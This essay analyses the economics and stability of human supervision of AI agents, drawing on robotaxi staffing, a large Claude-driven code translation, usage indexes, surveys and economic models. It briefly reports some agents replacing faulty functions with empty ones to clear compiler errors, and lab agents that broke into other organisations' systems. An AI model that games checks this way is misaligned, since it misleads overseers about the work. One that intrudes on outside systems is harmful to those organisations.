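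Supervision on these terms can still save more than it costs. If the 140 agents each settle five claims an hour with 99.9% accuracy, they make 0.7 errors an hour across 700 claims. If alerts point the supervisor to half of those errors and she stops 80% of the ones flagged in time, she catches 40% of all errors. At $950 saved per catch, she saves the insurer about $266 an hour and costs $60. On these figures, her savings cover her cost until the agents reach about 99.98% accuracy, whereas a reviewer who reads every claim stops covering their cost at about 99.2%. However, 60% of the errors still get through.

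The formula is easy to misuse because a company's records show only the interventions its supervisors made, which may be far fewer than the agents needed. If each agent needs help every two hours but the supervisor notices only one problem in ten, the records will show one intervention per agent every 20 hours. The company may then conclude that she can manage 140 agents instead of 14. With that many agents, she would notice an even smaller share of the problems, and the records would show even fewer interventions per agent.

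The formula also leaves out waiting. If requests arrive at random and each takes exactly six minutes, a standard queueing formula puts the average wait at

*h*·*u*/(2·(1 − *u*)).

The average wait for help is seven minutes when requests take up 70% of the supervisor's time, and 27 minutes when they take up 90%. A company that wants quick help for its agents therefore has to pay for idle time. It also needs spare capacity for problems that affect many agents at once. If all 140 agents ask for help at the same moment, the supervisor has 14 hours of work, and the agents at the end of the queue wait until the next day.

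### Robotaxis

Robotaxi companies already staff this way. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one person for about 43 vehicles, though some of the fleet will have been off the road. Waymo also provided more than 400,000 rides a week, so it had less than 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride. HumanProgress argues that the cars must therefore be handling the vast majority of situations themselves. It contrasts this with China, where regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, a rule they have since loosened. At $60 per staff hour, the Chinese ratio would cost $20 per vehicle-hour and Waymo's would cost $1.40.

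The ratio doesn't show how often the cars needed help or how much depended on it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies he asked refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the companies have enough staff.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 tested Waymo's staffing. Its cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 junctions without working lights on the Saturday of the power cut, and Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the surge of requests created a backlog, which added to congestion in some places. In an interview with Fortune (2025), the vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman called this an "operational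 management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Some cars also blocked one another, and Stanford CIS suggests that remote assistance may struggle to clear such a jam if it treats each vehicle separately, because someone may have to move one car before another can leave.

A quick answer can also be wrong. The companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a human remote assistant.

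### One engineer and 64 agents

Software provides a more impressive case. Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from Zig into Rust, a language that prevents many kinds of memory error. In May 2026, he ran about 50 workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 agents working at once. Typically, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults and a fourth made corrections.

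Sumner could not have approved every change. The translation added about a million lines, and reading them at ten lines a minute would take about 1,700 hours. He monitored the output, read a lot of the code himself, and changed the workflow's instructions when he found a problem. Early on, for example, agents interfered with one another's unfinished work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, some agents dealt with compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

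The staffing formula assumes that each intervention helps one agent, but a change to shared instructions can prevent the same mistake in all 64. If one correction replaces ten, the supervisor can manage ten times as many agents. Changing shared instructions is probably the best way to supervise many similar agents, though a bad change will also affect all of them.

Sumner estimates that the work used about $165,000 of computing at list prices and would otherwise have taken three engineers a year. Even at $60 an hour, those engineers would have cost about $360,000. But Bun was easier to supervise than most projects because it already had a test suite with more than a million checks that worked in either language. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed, and the translation still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. Willison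 (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found convincing evidence that it used the new version, which supports the claim that the translation was good enough to release.

OpenAI's agents needed more individual help. In the six months before its September report, more than half of successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, which is at least one intervention for every two such tasks. OpenAI doesn't report how long the agents or the interventions took, but as an illustration, if an agent took an hour over each task and an intervention took six minutes, one person could supervise at most 14 agents. Many of these successes came from a person and an agent working together, so a company that removed the person could not expect the same success rate.

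### From approving to interrupting

Users of coding agents seem to move towards human-on-the-loop supervision as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied this in Claude Code, which by default asks users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for less experienced users.

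Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent. The Decoder emphasizes the extra freedom and thinks users don't intervene much more often. Neither reading shows how many errors users missed. Interruptions are a poor measure of supervision because many have nothing to do with mistakes. In 32% of cases, users were adding missing technical information or making corrections, but in 17% Claude was too slow or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help.

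A supervisor could spend much less time watching an agent that asked for help when it needed it. Claude stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models had not improved at spotting their own wrong answers on assistant tasks, which gives some reason to doubt that Claude's stops are well timed.

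Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. About 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. If that figure is roughly right, a company could require approval only for irreversible actions, about one in 125, which would cost far less than approving everything. However, Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see any later reviews inside its customers' systems.

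### Supervision or autonomy under another name

A supervisor is in control only if she can notice a problem, understand it and stop the agent before it does serious, irreversible harm. Knight's staff were at work that morning and had received the emails, but by that standard they were not supervising its trading software. The insurer's supervisor does better if the insurer holds payments until five o'clock, because she can still stop a wrong one hours after an agent has approved it. But her 140 agents approve 5,600 payments in an eight-hour day, which leaves her about a second and a half of spare time for each, so she depends on alerts to find the wrong ones. If the alerts miss half of the wrong payments, she can't catch many more than half, however careful she is.

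Waymo's remote assistance staff answer when a car asks for help, and the car can reject their advice. They don't continuously monitor the cars, so ordinary driving doesn't meet the definition of human on the loop. This may well be safe, but Waymo's success isn't evidence that supervised AI can compete, because its business relies on autonomous vehicles. Sumner had much more control over the Bun translation than Waymo's staff have over the cars. He could change how every agent worked, and nothing reached Bun's main code until he merged it.

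A company can find out which kind of arrangement it has by planting errors in its agents' work and timing how long the supervisor takes to stop them. It should test on both busy and quiet days, because a supervisor who catches most errors on an ordinary afternoon may catch almost none when all 140 agents need her at once.

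## How much autonomy firms and laboratories have granted so far

Companies rarely publish tests of that kind, so most of the evidence about how much autonomy they have granted is indirect. It also tends to blur the differences between three kinds of use. An insurer *uses AI* if a claims handler asks a chatbot to summarise a long letter. It *uses an agent* if software reads the letter, looks up the policy and prepares a payment. It uses an agent *without supervision* only if nobody can stop the payment before it goes out. Most surveys ask companies whether they use AI or agents, but not who approves what the agents do, so they count a company whose staff approve every payment the same as one that has stopped checking.

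### What company surveys count

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which reports on McKinsey's survey of AI in business, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion are "scaling" AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Scaling roughly means using agents beyond a trial. Among smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%.

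The overall share of respondents scaling agents has risen less than the headline suggests. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that McKinsey received 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June, 36% of them from people at large organisations. Given that mix, about 28% of all respondents are scaling agents, up from about 24% the year before if the mix was similar then. Most companies also use agents in only a small part of their work. Only 12% of respondents are scaling them in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

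In the same survey, 37% of respondents said AI had at least some effect on their organisation's earnings. McKinsey treats this share as unchanged from the previous year, although IT Brief Australia gives that year's figure as 39%. If most companies can't yet detect an effect of AI on their earnings, those that keep people in charge are probably not losing much business to rivals that don't. However, the question covers all uses of AI, and respondents may not know what their company's earnings would have been without it.

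McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it gains when executives think their largest competitors are moving ahead. The flat earnings figure is less obviously good publicity for AI, but companies that have bought AI and seen no profit are also potential clients. The survey also counts respondents rather than how much work agents do, so an insurer with one agent that sorts its post could count the same as one whose agents settle most of its claims.

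### Delegation and collaboration in Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index uses records of what people do with its model Claude, which avoids some of these problems. Software sorts a sample of anonymised conversations into five types, two of which count as *automation*. In a "directive" conversation, the user gives Claude a task, such as translating a document, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user gives Claude a task and reacts to the result, for example by asking for a more casual version of an email. The other three types count as *augmentation*. In these, the user works through a task with Claude, learns from it or asks it to check something.

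In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) gave figures for Claude.ai, its chat service, which imply these shares:

| | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

The share of Claude use in which people hand over whole tasks fell four points between August and November, reversing much of its rapid earlier rise. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to collaborate. It still thinks the underlying trend is towards automation because the November share was four points higher than in January, but the fall since August was just as large, so this is weak evidence. By February 2026, augmentation, in which people collaborate with Claude, had edged up to 53%, according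 to PPC Land.

Businesses that use Claude through an *API*, which lets their own software send requests to the model, delegate more than Claude.ai users do. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of business use through the API as automation, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. Automation still dominated API use in November, when office and administrative work had grown to 13% of requests.

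In the March 2026 edition, however, Anthropic (2026) reported that automation had "decreased sharply" in the API data. PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified, which seems plausible. The coding agent Claude Code had become a large part of the traffic, and it splits a job into many small requests that Anthropic labels as separate tasks. The fall is therefore poor evidence that companies took work back from their agents.

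The latest edition, from June 2026, replaces the overall split with a rating of how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Anthropic (2026) found that the average rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Claude's chat service and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same kinds of task. For example, someone writing a blog post typically went through 13 rounds with Claude in chat or Cowork, but gave Claude Code a single instruction. Among conversations that used the same class of model, the gap was still 0.26 points. The autonomy people grant seems to depend partly on the product they use, so a company could change how much its staff delegate without buying a better model.

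People also stay involved in better-paid work. Users took 1.53 times as many turns in conversations about tasks from high-wage occupations as in those about tasks from low-wage occupations, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. We would expect this from the checking condition if mistakes in better-paid work cost more, although the tasks may simply take longer.

More experienced users of Claude.ai delegate less. This surprised Anthropic, which had earlier suggested the opposite. Its study of Claude Code found that experienced users were more likely to let the agent run without approving its actions. The two results are compatible because a user can stop approving individual steps and still send the finished work back for changes.

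None of these figures measures supervision directly. If a claims handler tells Claude to draft a refusal letter and reads it before posting it, the conversation counts as automated. But Claude took no action and she made the decision, so this is Tool AI by the definitions used here. The API figures have the same problem. Automated trading and market operations, one of the workflows whose share at least doubled between November and February, includes proposing investments and telling traders about market conditions. A trader may well decide what to buy, but Anthropic sees only the request and Claude's answer.

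### Freelance projects without human help

The Remote Labor Index instead measures how much paid work agents can do with no human help. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with the data company Scale AI. According to Scale AI, they chose freelance work because each project is a complete job with a clear brief and a price. Epoch AI reports that the index contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, which together took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. The median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200, but the averages were about 25 hours and $600, so a few large projects make up much of the total.

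An agent gets the brief and must deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project, and mark it as failing, meeting or exceeding the standard a client would accept. According to Scale Labs, three evaluators decide by majority vote, and they agreed 94.4% of the time. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work meets or exceeds the standard.

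United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reports the first results, and The Decoder the most recent:

| | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% |
| | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

The best agent went from completing about six of the 240 projects to about 39. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, considers this a significant improvement, though he co-founded Anthropic, whose model came first. Some of the gain may come from better software around the models, since the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that the newer ones had stronger "scaffolding".

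A client who paid for such work without checking it would still be disappointed about five times in six. But the agent can be worth using if somebody checks the result. Suppose a client lets the agent try a $200 project first and hires a freelancer only if the result isn't good enough. At an automation rate of 16.1%, she saves an average of about $32 in freelancers' fees. If her time costs $60 an hour and running the agent costs $12, she saves money overall if she can check the result within 20 minutes. At 2.5%, she would have saved only $5 in fees, less than the cost of running the agent. The improvement has therefore made AI commercially useful for some of these projects, but only with supervision.

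### Inside the laboratories

AI laboratories have gone further than most companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work that Claude led, and Anthropic did not find Claude fully autonomous on any part of the work it measured.

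Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and they may have set too low a bar for what counts as leading. If the bar was equally low in both months, the rapid rise would still be real, although 26% could be too high. The index also doesn't show how closely people supervised the work. Supervision could mean reading every result or glancing at a weekly summary, and a researcher who only glances at the summary is less likely to notice a subtle mistake.

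*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents that staff used interactively were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. An employee who did nothing but watch her agents would therefore have ten minutes for each hour of their work. Even non-technical staff would need half of their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have responded by building tools that show them what the agents are doing, and by monitoring whole sequences of agents' work.

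Software development faces the same pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by June, human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company called a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Its employees so far seem to be responding by shifting from reading the work to monitoring it, which keeps people on the loop but makes their checks less thorough.

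Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the wider economy. It may be in some respects, but the company makes the agents and employs people who are unusually good at spotting their mistakes. Much of its work is also code, which a computer can test. An insurer that copied Anthropic's ratio of agents to staff would take a greater risk, because it has no comparable automated test for whether a claimant is lying.

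### Restoring people and removing review

The best-known reversal is at Klarna, a Swedish payments company, which announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person. He admitted that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered.

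Klarna kept the assistant and hired the new staff to talk to customers who wanted a person, not to approve the AI's replies. The hiring, which writers often cite as proof that companies still need people, added no human supervision of the AI. An insurer could likewise let its agent settle claims without human approval and hire people to answer a complaints line open to every customer.

In contrast, the software company that He and colleagues studied began letting some code changes through with no human involvement. This removed human review rather than just expanding the use of agents. Software could test those changes and developers could undo bad ones, whereas Klarna's customers had no comparable way to undo a mistake.

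Most companies probably make less visible changes. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. Since all these companies were Anthropic's customers, they may be keener on AI than most. Still, less hiring can weaken supervision without anyone deciding to do so. If an insurer's AI agents handle three times as many claims and the number of human handlers stays the same, each handler must review claims three times as fast or leave two thirds unread.

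### Why companies supervise AI today

Even a perfect count of supervised work would not show whether supervision will last, because companies may supervise for different reasons. If they do it because the technology is immature and makes too many mistakes, reviewers should disappear as the error rate falls, first from claims for dented doors and much later from claims for serious injuries. If customers will keep wanting a person and will pay for one, reviewers should remain on the decisions customers care about, even when the AI is right 99.9% of the time. If companies supervise because of regulation, the amount of review should depend mostly on the law. Californian employers would then start reviewing automated dismissals by July 2027, when the state's new rule takes effect, while employers in states without such a rule would have no reason to do the same.

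Immature technology is enough to explain much of today's supervision. An agent that fails at five in six freelance projects needs checking whatever customers or legislators want, so the checking is little evidence of what they want. Anthropic's research and development also fits this explanation, because Claude took over more of the work within six months, and customers and the law had little influence on it. Klarna's case is harder to interpret. Siemiatkowski's complaint about quality suggests that a better assistant could replace the new staff, but his promise that customers could always reach a person suggests that some customers would still want to.

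The overall share of AI work that people review can also mislead because companies give AI new kinds of work. Suppose an insurer's AI handles 900 claims for dented doors, half of which a person reviews, and 100 injury claims, all of which a person reviews. The insurer reviews 55% of all claims. A year later, it reviews 40% of the door claims and 90% of the injury claims, but the AI now handles 900 of each. The insurer has given the AI more autonomy on both kinds of claim, yet the share it reviews has risen to 65%.

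The Economic Index's one-point rise in augmentation between November 2025 and February 2026 could reflect a change in users and tasks, even if nobody changed how much they delegated. Over those months, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai, personal use rose from 35% to 42%, and coding moved to the API. A better test would follow one type of insurance claim at one insurer for several years, recording the AI's error rate and the share of claims that a person reviewed. If errors became rare and the insurer kept its reviewers without any law requiring them, that would be good evidence of lasting demand for human review.

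## Whether supervised AI is a stable equilibrium

Nobody has yet followed insurers long enough to collect such evidence, so a forecast has to rest on companies' incentives. Economists call an arrangement an *equilibrium* if nobody gains by leaving it while everyone else stays. For supervised AI to be a *stable* equilibrium, no company should gain by dropping supervision at today's costs, and this should remain true as AI improves and the price of checking its work changes.

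### A firm that bears part of the loss

Companies often don't bear the full cost of their mistakes. Suppose a wrongly refused claim costs $1,000 in total, of which the insurer bears $300 in complaints and lost business, and the driver bears the rest. Let φ be the insurer's share of the loss, here 0.3. The insurer still pays the full cost of each check and of repairing each error the reviewer catches, so it keeps the check only when

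(1 − *p*)·*d*·(φ*L* − *r*) > *v* + *w*.

As before, the AI is right 95% of the time, the reviewer catches 80% of its errors and a repair costs $50. Checking a claim is worth $38 to society but only $10 (0.05 × 0.8 × $250) to the insurer. If each check costs $20, the insurer loses $10 on it, even though society gains $18. The insurer will therefore stop checking, and supervision fails at today's costs.

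Liability can restore the check by raising φ, the insurer's share of the loss. The $20 check pays for itself once that share exceeds 55%, so courts would have to shift another $250 per error from drivers to the insurer. An expected penalty of more than $10 for each missing check would have the same effect.

But the more accurate the AI is, the larger the share of the loss the insurer must bear for it to keep the check. At 97% accuracy, that share would have to be more than 88%. Above about 97.4%, the check costs more than it saves even when we count everybody's losses, so the end of human review is not always a market failure. A $6 reviewer is worth keeping until the AI is right 99.2% of the time, but an insurer with φ at 0.3 will dismiss the reviewer at 97%, so competition does harm when accuracy is between those two figures.

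### When firms would welcome a shared rule

Sometimes companies themselves would be better off if a rule bound all of them. Suppose two insurers share a market, and each error costs the insurer that makes it $300, the driver $300 and the other insurer $400, because drivers lose trust in automated claims generally. A $20 check then saves the insurer that pays for it $10 and its rival $16. Compared with a market in which neither checks, an insurer gains or loses this much per claim:

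| | Rival checks | Rival doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer checks | +$6 | −$10 |
| Insurer doesn't check | +$16 | $0 |

An insurer is $10 better off not checking, whatever its rival does. But if neither checks, each ends up with nothing instead of $6. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and both would gain from a rule that made them check.

The insurers might keep such an agreement without a court to enforce it, provided inspection exposes cheating quickly. Suppose one insurer secretly stops checking, and the other finds out after a month and stops too. The first insurer gains an extra $10 per claim for that month, then loses $6 per claim for as long as the agreement stays broken. Within two months of being caught, it is worse off overall. If discovery takes a year, the insurer stays ahead for another 20 months, and one with impatient shareholders may well try it.

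If drivers bore all of the remaining $700, the insurers would have no reason to make this agreement. Each would save $10 per claim if neither checked, so they would probably lobby together against a law requiring checks.

### Pauses and pledges at the laboratories

AI laboratories faced a similar choice in 2026 over how fast to develop their models. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in February. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the table, since a company that holds back while its rival carries on takes the loss and gets too little of the benefit.

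In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for a collective solution in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators embedded in the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Embedded evaluators are a sensible place to start because they would shorten the time it takes to discover cheating.

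The laboratories have agreed on much less about slowing down. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. At the White House on 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay.

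OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI stopped some of its training, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both had recently disclosed that their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so each could expect to bear much of the loss from another incident. In the formula, φ had risen. But these pauses lasted weeks, and they concern how companies develop AI, not whether customers approve its actions, so they are evidence about insurers only by analogy.

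### Catalini, Hui and Wu on changing costs

The most detailed argument that supervision will not survive changing costs comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They call the human-in-the-loop equilibrium "dynamically unstable". Their model compares two costs for every task. The cost to automate it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result is

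expert's wage × time until the result is known / expert's experience.

A programmer learns within milliseconds that code won't compile, but a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the result. A company automates a task when doing so costs less than a person's wage, and has someone verify the result when that costs less than its verification budget. This gives four zones of work, shown here with examples from insurance:

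| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | *Safe industrial zone*: settling claims for dented doors | *Runaway risk zone*: pricing flood cover for the next 20 years |
| Expensive to automate | *Human artisan zone*: inspecting a wrecked lorry at the roadside | *Pure tacit zone*: choosing the next chief executive |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top. If experts become less experienced, tasks move from left to right. Both changes enlarge the runaway risk zone, where companies use AI without checking it because they keep the savings and other people bear much of the loss. Catalini and colleagues also show that companies check too little whenever they bear only part of the loss, and that checking falls towards zero as their share of the loss does.

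They expect experience to decline because AI takes over the simple work from which junior staff learn, a process they call the *Missing Junior Loop*. In their core model, the stock of experience eventually settles at

(routine work + simulated practice) / rate at which experience fades.

Suppose the insurer's handlers gain eight units of experience a year from routine claims and two from training exercises, and lose a tenth of their accumulated experience each year. Their experience settles at 100 units. If AI takes all the routine claims, their experience falls towards 20 units, and verification becomes five times as expensive. The insurer could prevent this by expanding the exercises until they provide ten units a year.

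The senior staff have a different problem, called the *Codifier's Curse*. Whenever an expert corrects the AI, the company can record the correction and use it to train the next version. A fraud specialist who explains why a letter looks suspicious helps automate her own job. She can't stop this by refusing, because another specialist will sell much the same knowledge.

Catalini and colleagues see two possible long-run outcomes. In a *Hollow Economy*, output looks high, but much of it fails to do what people wanted and is too expensive to check. In an *Augmented Economy*, people can still check what matters because society has invested in simulated training and better tools for inspecting AI, and has adopted liability rules that make companies pay for the harm they cause.

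### Assumptions and results

The model takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given. It also assumes that people do less routine work as AI does more, that experience comes from practice and fades without it, and that verification becomes more expensive as experience declines.

From these assumptions, Catalini and colleagues prove that AI can eventually do every task for less than a person's wage, and that the share of work people verify can never exceed the share they can afford to verify. They prove that this affordable share will not grow, and may shrink, if people lose routine work and no simulated practice replaces it. The proofs are sound, but the conclusions are close to the assumptions. They leave the Codifier's Curse as an extension, so it isn't part of the core model's feedback.

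They also don't estimate how quickly any of this will happen, and their equation suggests that experience fades slowly. If AI took over all the insurer's routine claims tomorrow, the handlers would still have about 60 of their 100 units of experience after seven years, and verification would cost about 1.7 times as much as now. If the AI's error rate halved every year, it would fall by a factor of 128 in that time. The AI would then probably make so few mistakes that the reviewers would lose their jobs long before they forgot how to find mistakes.

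There is some evidence that junior jobs are disappearing. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the figure at 19%. The original study found the decline mainly where AI replaced people's work rather than assisting them. This supports the first step of the argument, but it doesn't show that companies have become worse at checking AI.

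The argument depends most on the assumption that verification stays tied to human time. This is partly true by definition, because Catalini and colleagues count any check that software can perform, such as running a test on code, as execution, and only checks that need people as verification. It therefore matters how much checking still needs people. Formal proofs and the Bun translation needed little, but experts still took days to judge a research paper. The amount can also shrink quickly if someone finds a good automatic test.

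Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because similar systems make similar mistakes. They assume this effect is large but don't measure it.

Their formula for the cost of verification also fits accepting liability for a decision better than reviewing it. The directors could spend a few days reviewing the plan to sell flood cover, even though its results will take years to appear. In the checking condition, slow feedback mainly reduces *d*, the share of errors caught, because reviewers rarely learn whether they were right. Slow feedback can therefore make even a quick, cheap check worthless.

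*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models something close to the Codifier's Curse. In the model, data makes already automated tasks more productive and also lets companies automate new ones. The economy may end up partly or fully automated, depending on the conditions. Even if it becomes fully automated, people's share of tasks falls slowly in the long run, as a power of time. If that share were 1/*t* after *t* years, for example, people would still do 10% of tasks after ten years and 2.5% after 40. Experts who train their replacements might therefore still have decades of work.

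### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human control will last much longer than Catalini and colleagues fear. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took a long time to change the world. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a critical reading, the essay's central thesis is that AI will bring change gradually over decades and is unlikely to become powerful enough to escape human control.

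Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* separate the invention of a method from the development of products and their diffusion through the economy. Language models are an invention and an AI code editor is a product, but companies still have to reorganise their work around the editor. A model's test scores show little about how useful the product will be. Safety requirements, the law and the pace at which organisations change all slow diffusion.

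Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, partly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. In terms of the checking condition, *p* is low and the company bears most of the loss, which describes much of the present well. Prospect cites the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital that uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. It employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction. But the figure doesn't show how many of those radiologists check an AI's work, and the clinic may simply be taking more scans.

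Slow adoption gives companies and legislators more time, but it doesn't make supervision permanent, since a company could still remove its reviewers over 20 years. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the effects of AI may be gradual only at first, and that gradual effects would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. It also disputes that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that the social effects of a powerful technology are hard to predict from the technology alone, so their argument is a better guide to the next decade than to what happens once AI is much more capable.

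### When the remaining human task gains value

Economists have a more specific reason to think that automation can make people more valuable. In many jobs, one bad step ruins the whole result. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, points out that nobody wants a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Michael Kremer's 1993 *O-ring* model, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, describes such work by multiplying the qualities of the steps, so improving any step makes improvements to all the others worth more. David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), concludes that automating some steps raises the value of the remaining human ones.

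Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker can spend the time she saves on the tasks she still has. Suppose a claim has three tasks and a handler has three hours. She does a task at 80% quality in one hour, 90% in an hour and a half, and 96% in three hours, while a machine does any of them at 95%. The quality of the whole claim is then:

| Tasks the machine does | Quality of the claim |
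|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| One | 77% |
| Two | 87% |
| All three | 86% |

When the handler does all three tasks, improving one of them by one percentage point improves the claim by 0.64 points. Once the machine does the other two, the same improvement improves the claim by 0.9 points. Gans and Goldfarb find that wages can rise under partial automation for this reason, and that forecasts that only add up the tasks a machine can do will overstate how many people it displaces.

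But an insurer deciding whether to keep the handler compares her with the machine that could do her last task. She is one point better at it than the machine, so she raises the quality of the claim by 0.9 points. On a claim worth $1,000 that is about $9, and her three hours cost $180. She is worth her wages only on claims above about $20,000. If the machine's quality rises from 95% to 97%, it does all three tasks better than the two of them together, and she is no longer worth keeping on any claim. Her contribution is greatest just before she loses the job, and Gans and Goldfarb also find that steady improvements in machines can lead companies to automate several tasks at once.

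The remaining human task may not be supervision. The handler might spend her three hours interviewing witnesses while nobody checks the AI's work. The O-ring argument is good evidence that people can keep useful jobs alongside AI, but weaker evidence that those jobs will include approving what it does.

### Advisers and autonomous workers

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares an economy whose AI can work alone with one whose AI can only advise. People in the model differ in how much they know, and they meet problems of varying difficulty. Those who know less become workers, and those who know more become "solvers" who help with the problems the workers can't handle. Autonomous AI can take either role, but non-autonomous AI can only help people, much like Tool AI.

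Total output is strictly higher with autonomous AI, because a ban on independent work leaves some computing power idle. But the least knowledgeable workers do better with AI that only advises, since it helps them without competing for their jobs, while the most knowledgeable do better with autonomous AI, which can handle routine work for them. A government that restricts autonomy would therefore give up some output in return for less inequality, and it would find supporters among the workers who gain.

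This result counts against the idea that Tool AI can stay competitive without a law. It resembles Branwen's proof that an agent can always choose merely to advise, and it leaves out much of the case for supervision. In the model, an AI that can't solve a problem produces nothing. It never makes a harmful mistake, such as sending a payment to the wrong person, so nobody needs to check its work before it acts.

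The model is kinder to a looser form of supervision. When AI knows only as much as an ordinary worker, companies use it for routine work and have their best experts help with the problems it can't solve. No law requires this, and the companies choose it because it is profitable. If the AI solves a share *z* of its problems and each request for help takes *h* of the time the AI spends on a problem, one expert can support

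1 / (*h*·(1 − *z*))

In two of Ide and Talamàs's illustrations, *h* is a half and the AI solves either 42.5% or 85% of its problems. An expert could then support about 3.5 AI workers at the lower rate and 13 at the higher one.

The arrangement works because the AI in the model detects when it has failed and asks for help. Rabanser and colleagues found that real agents often don't.

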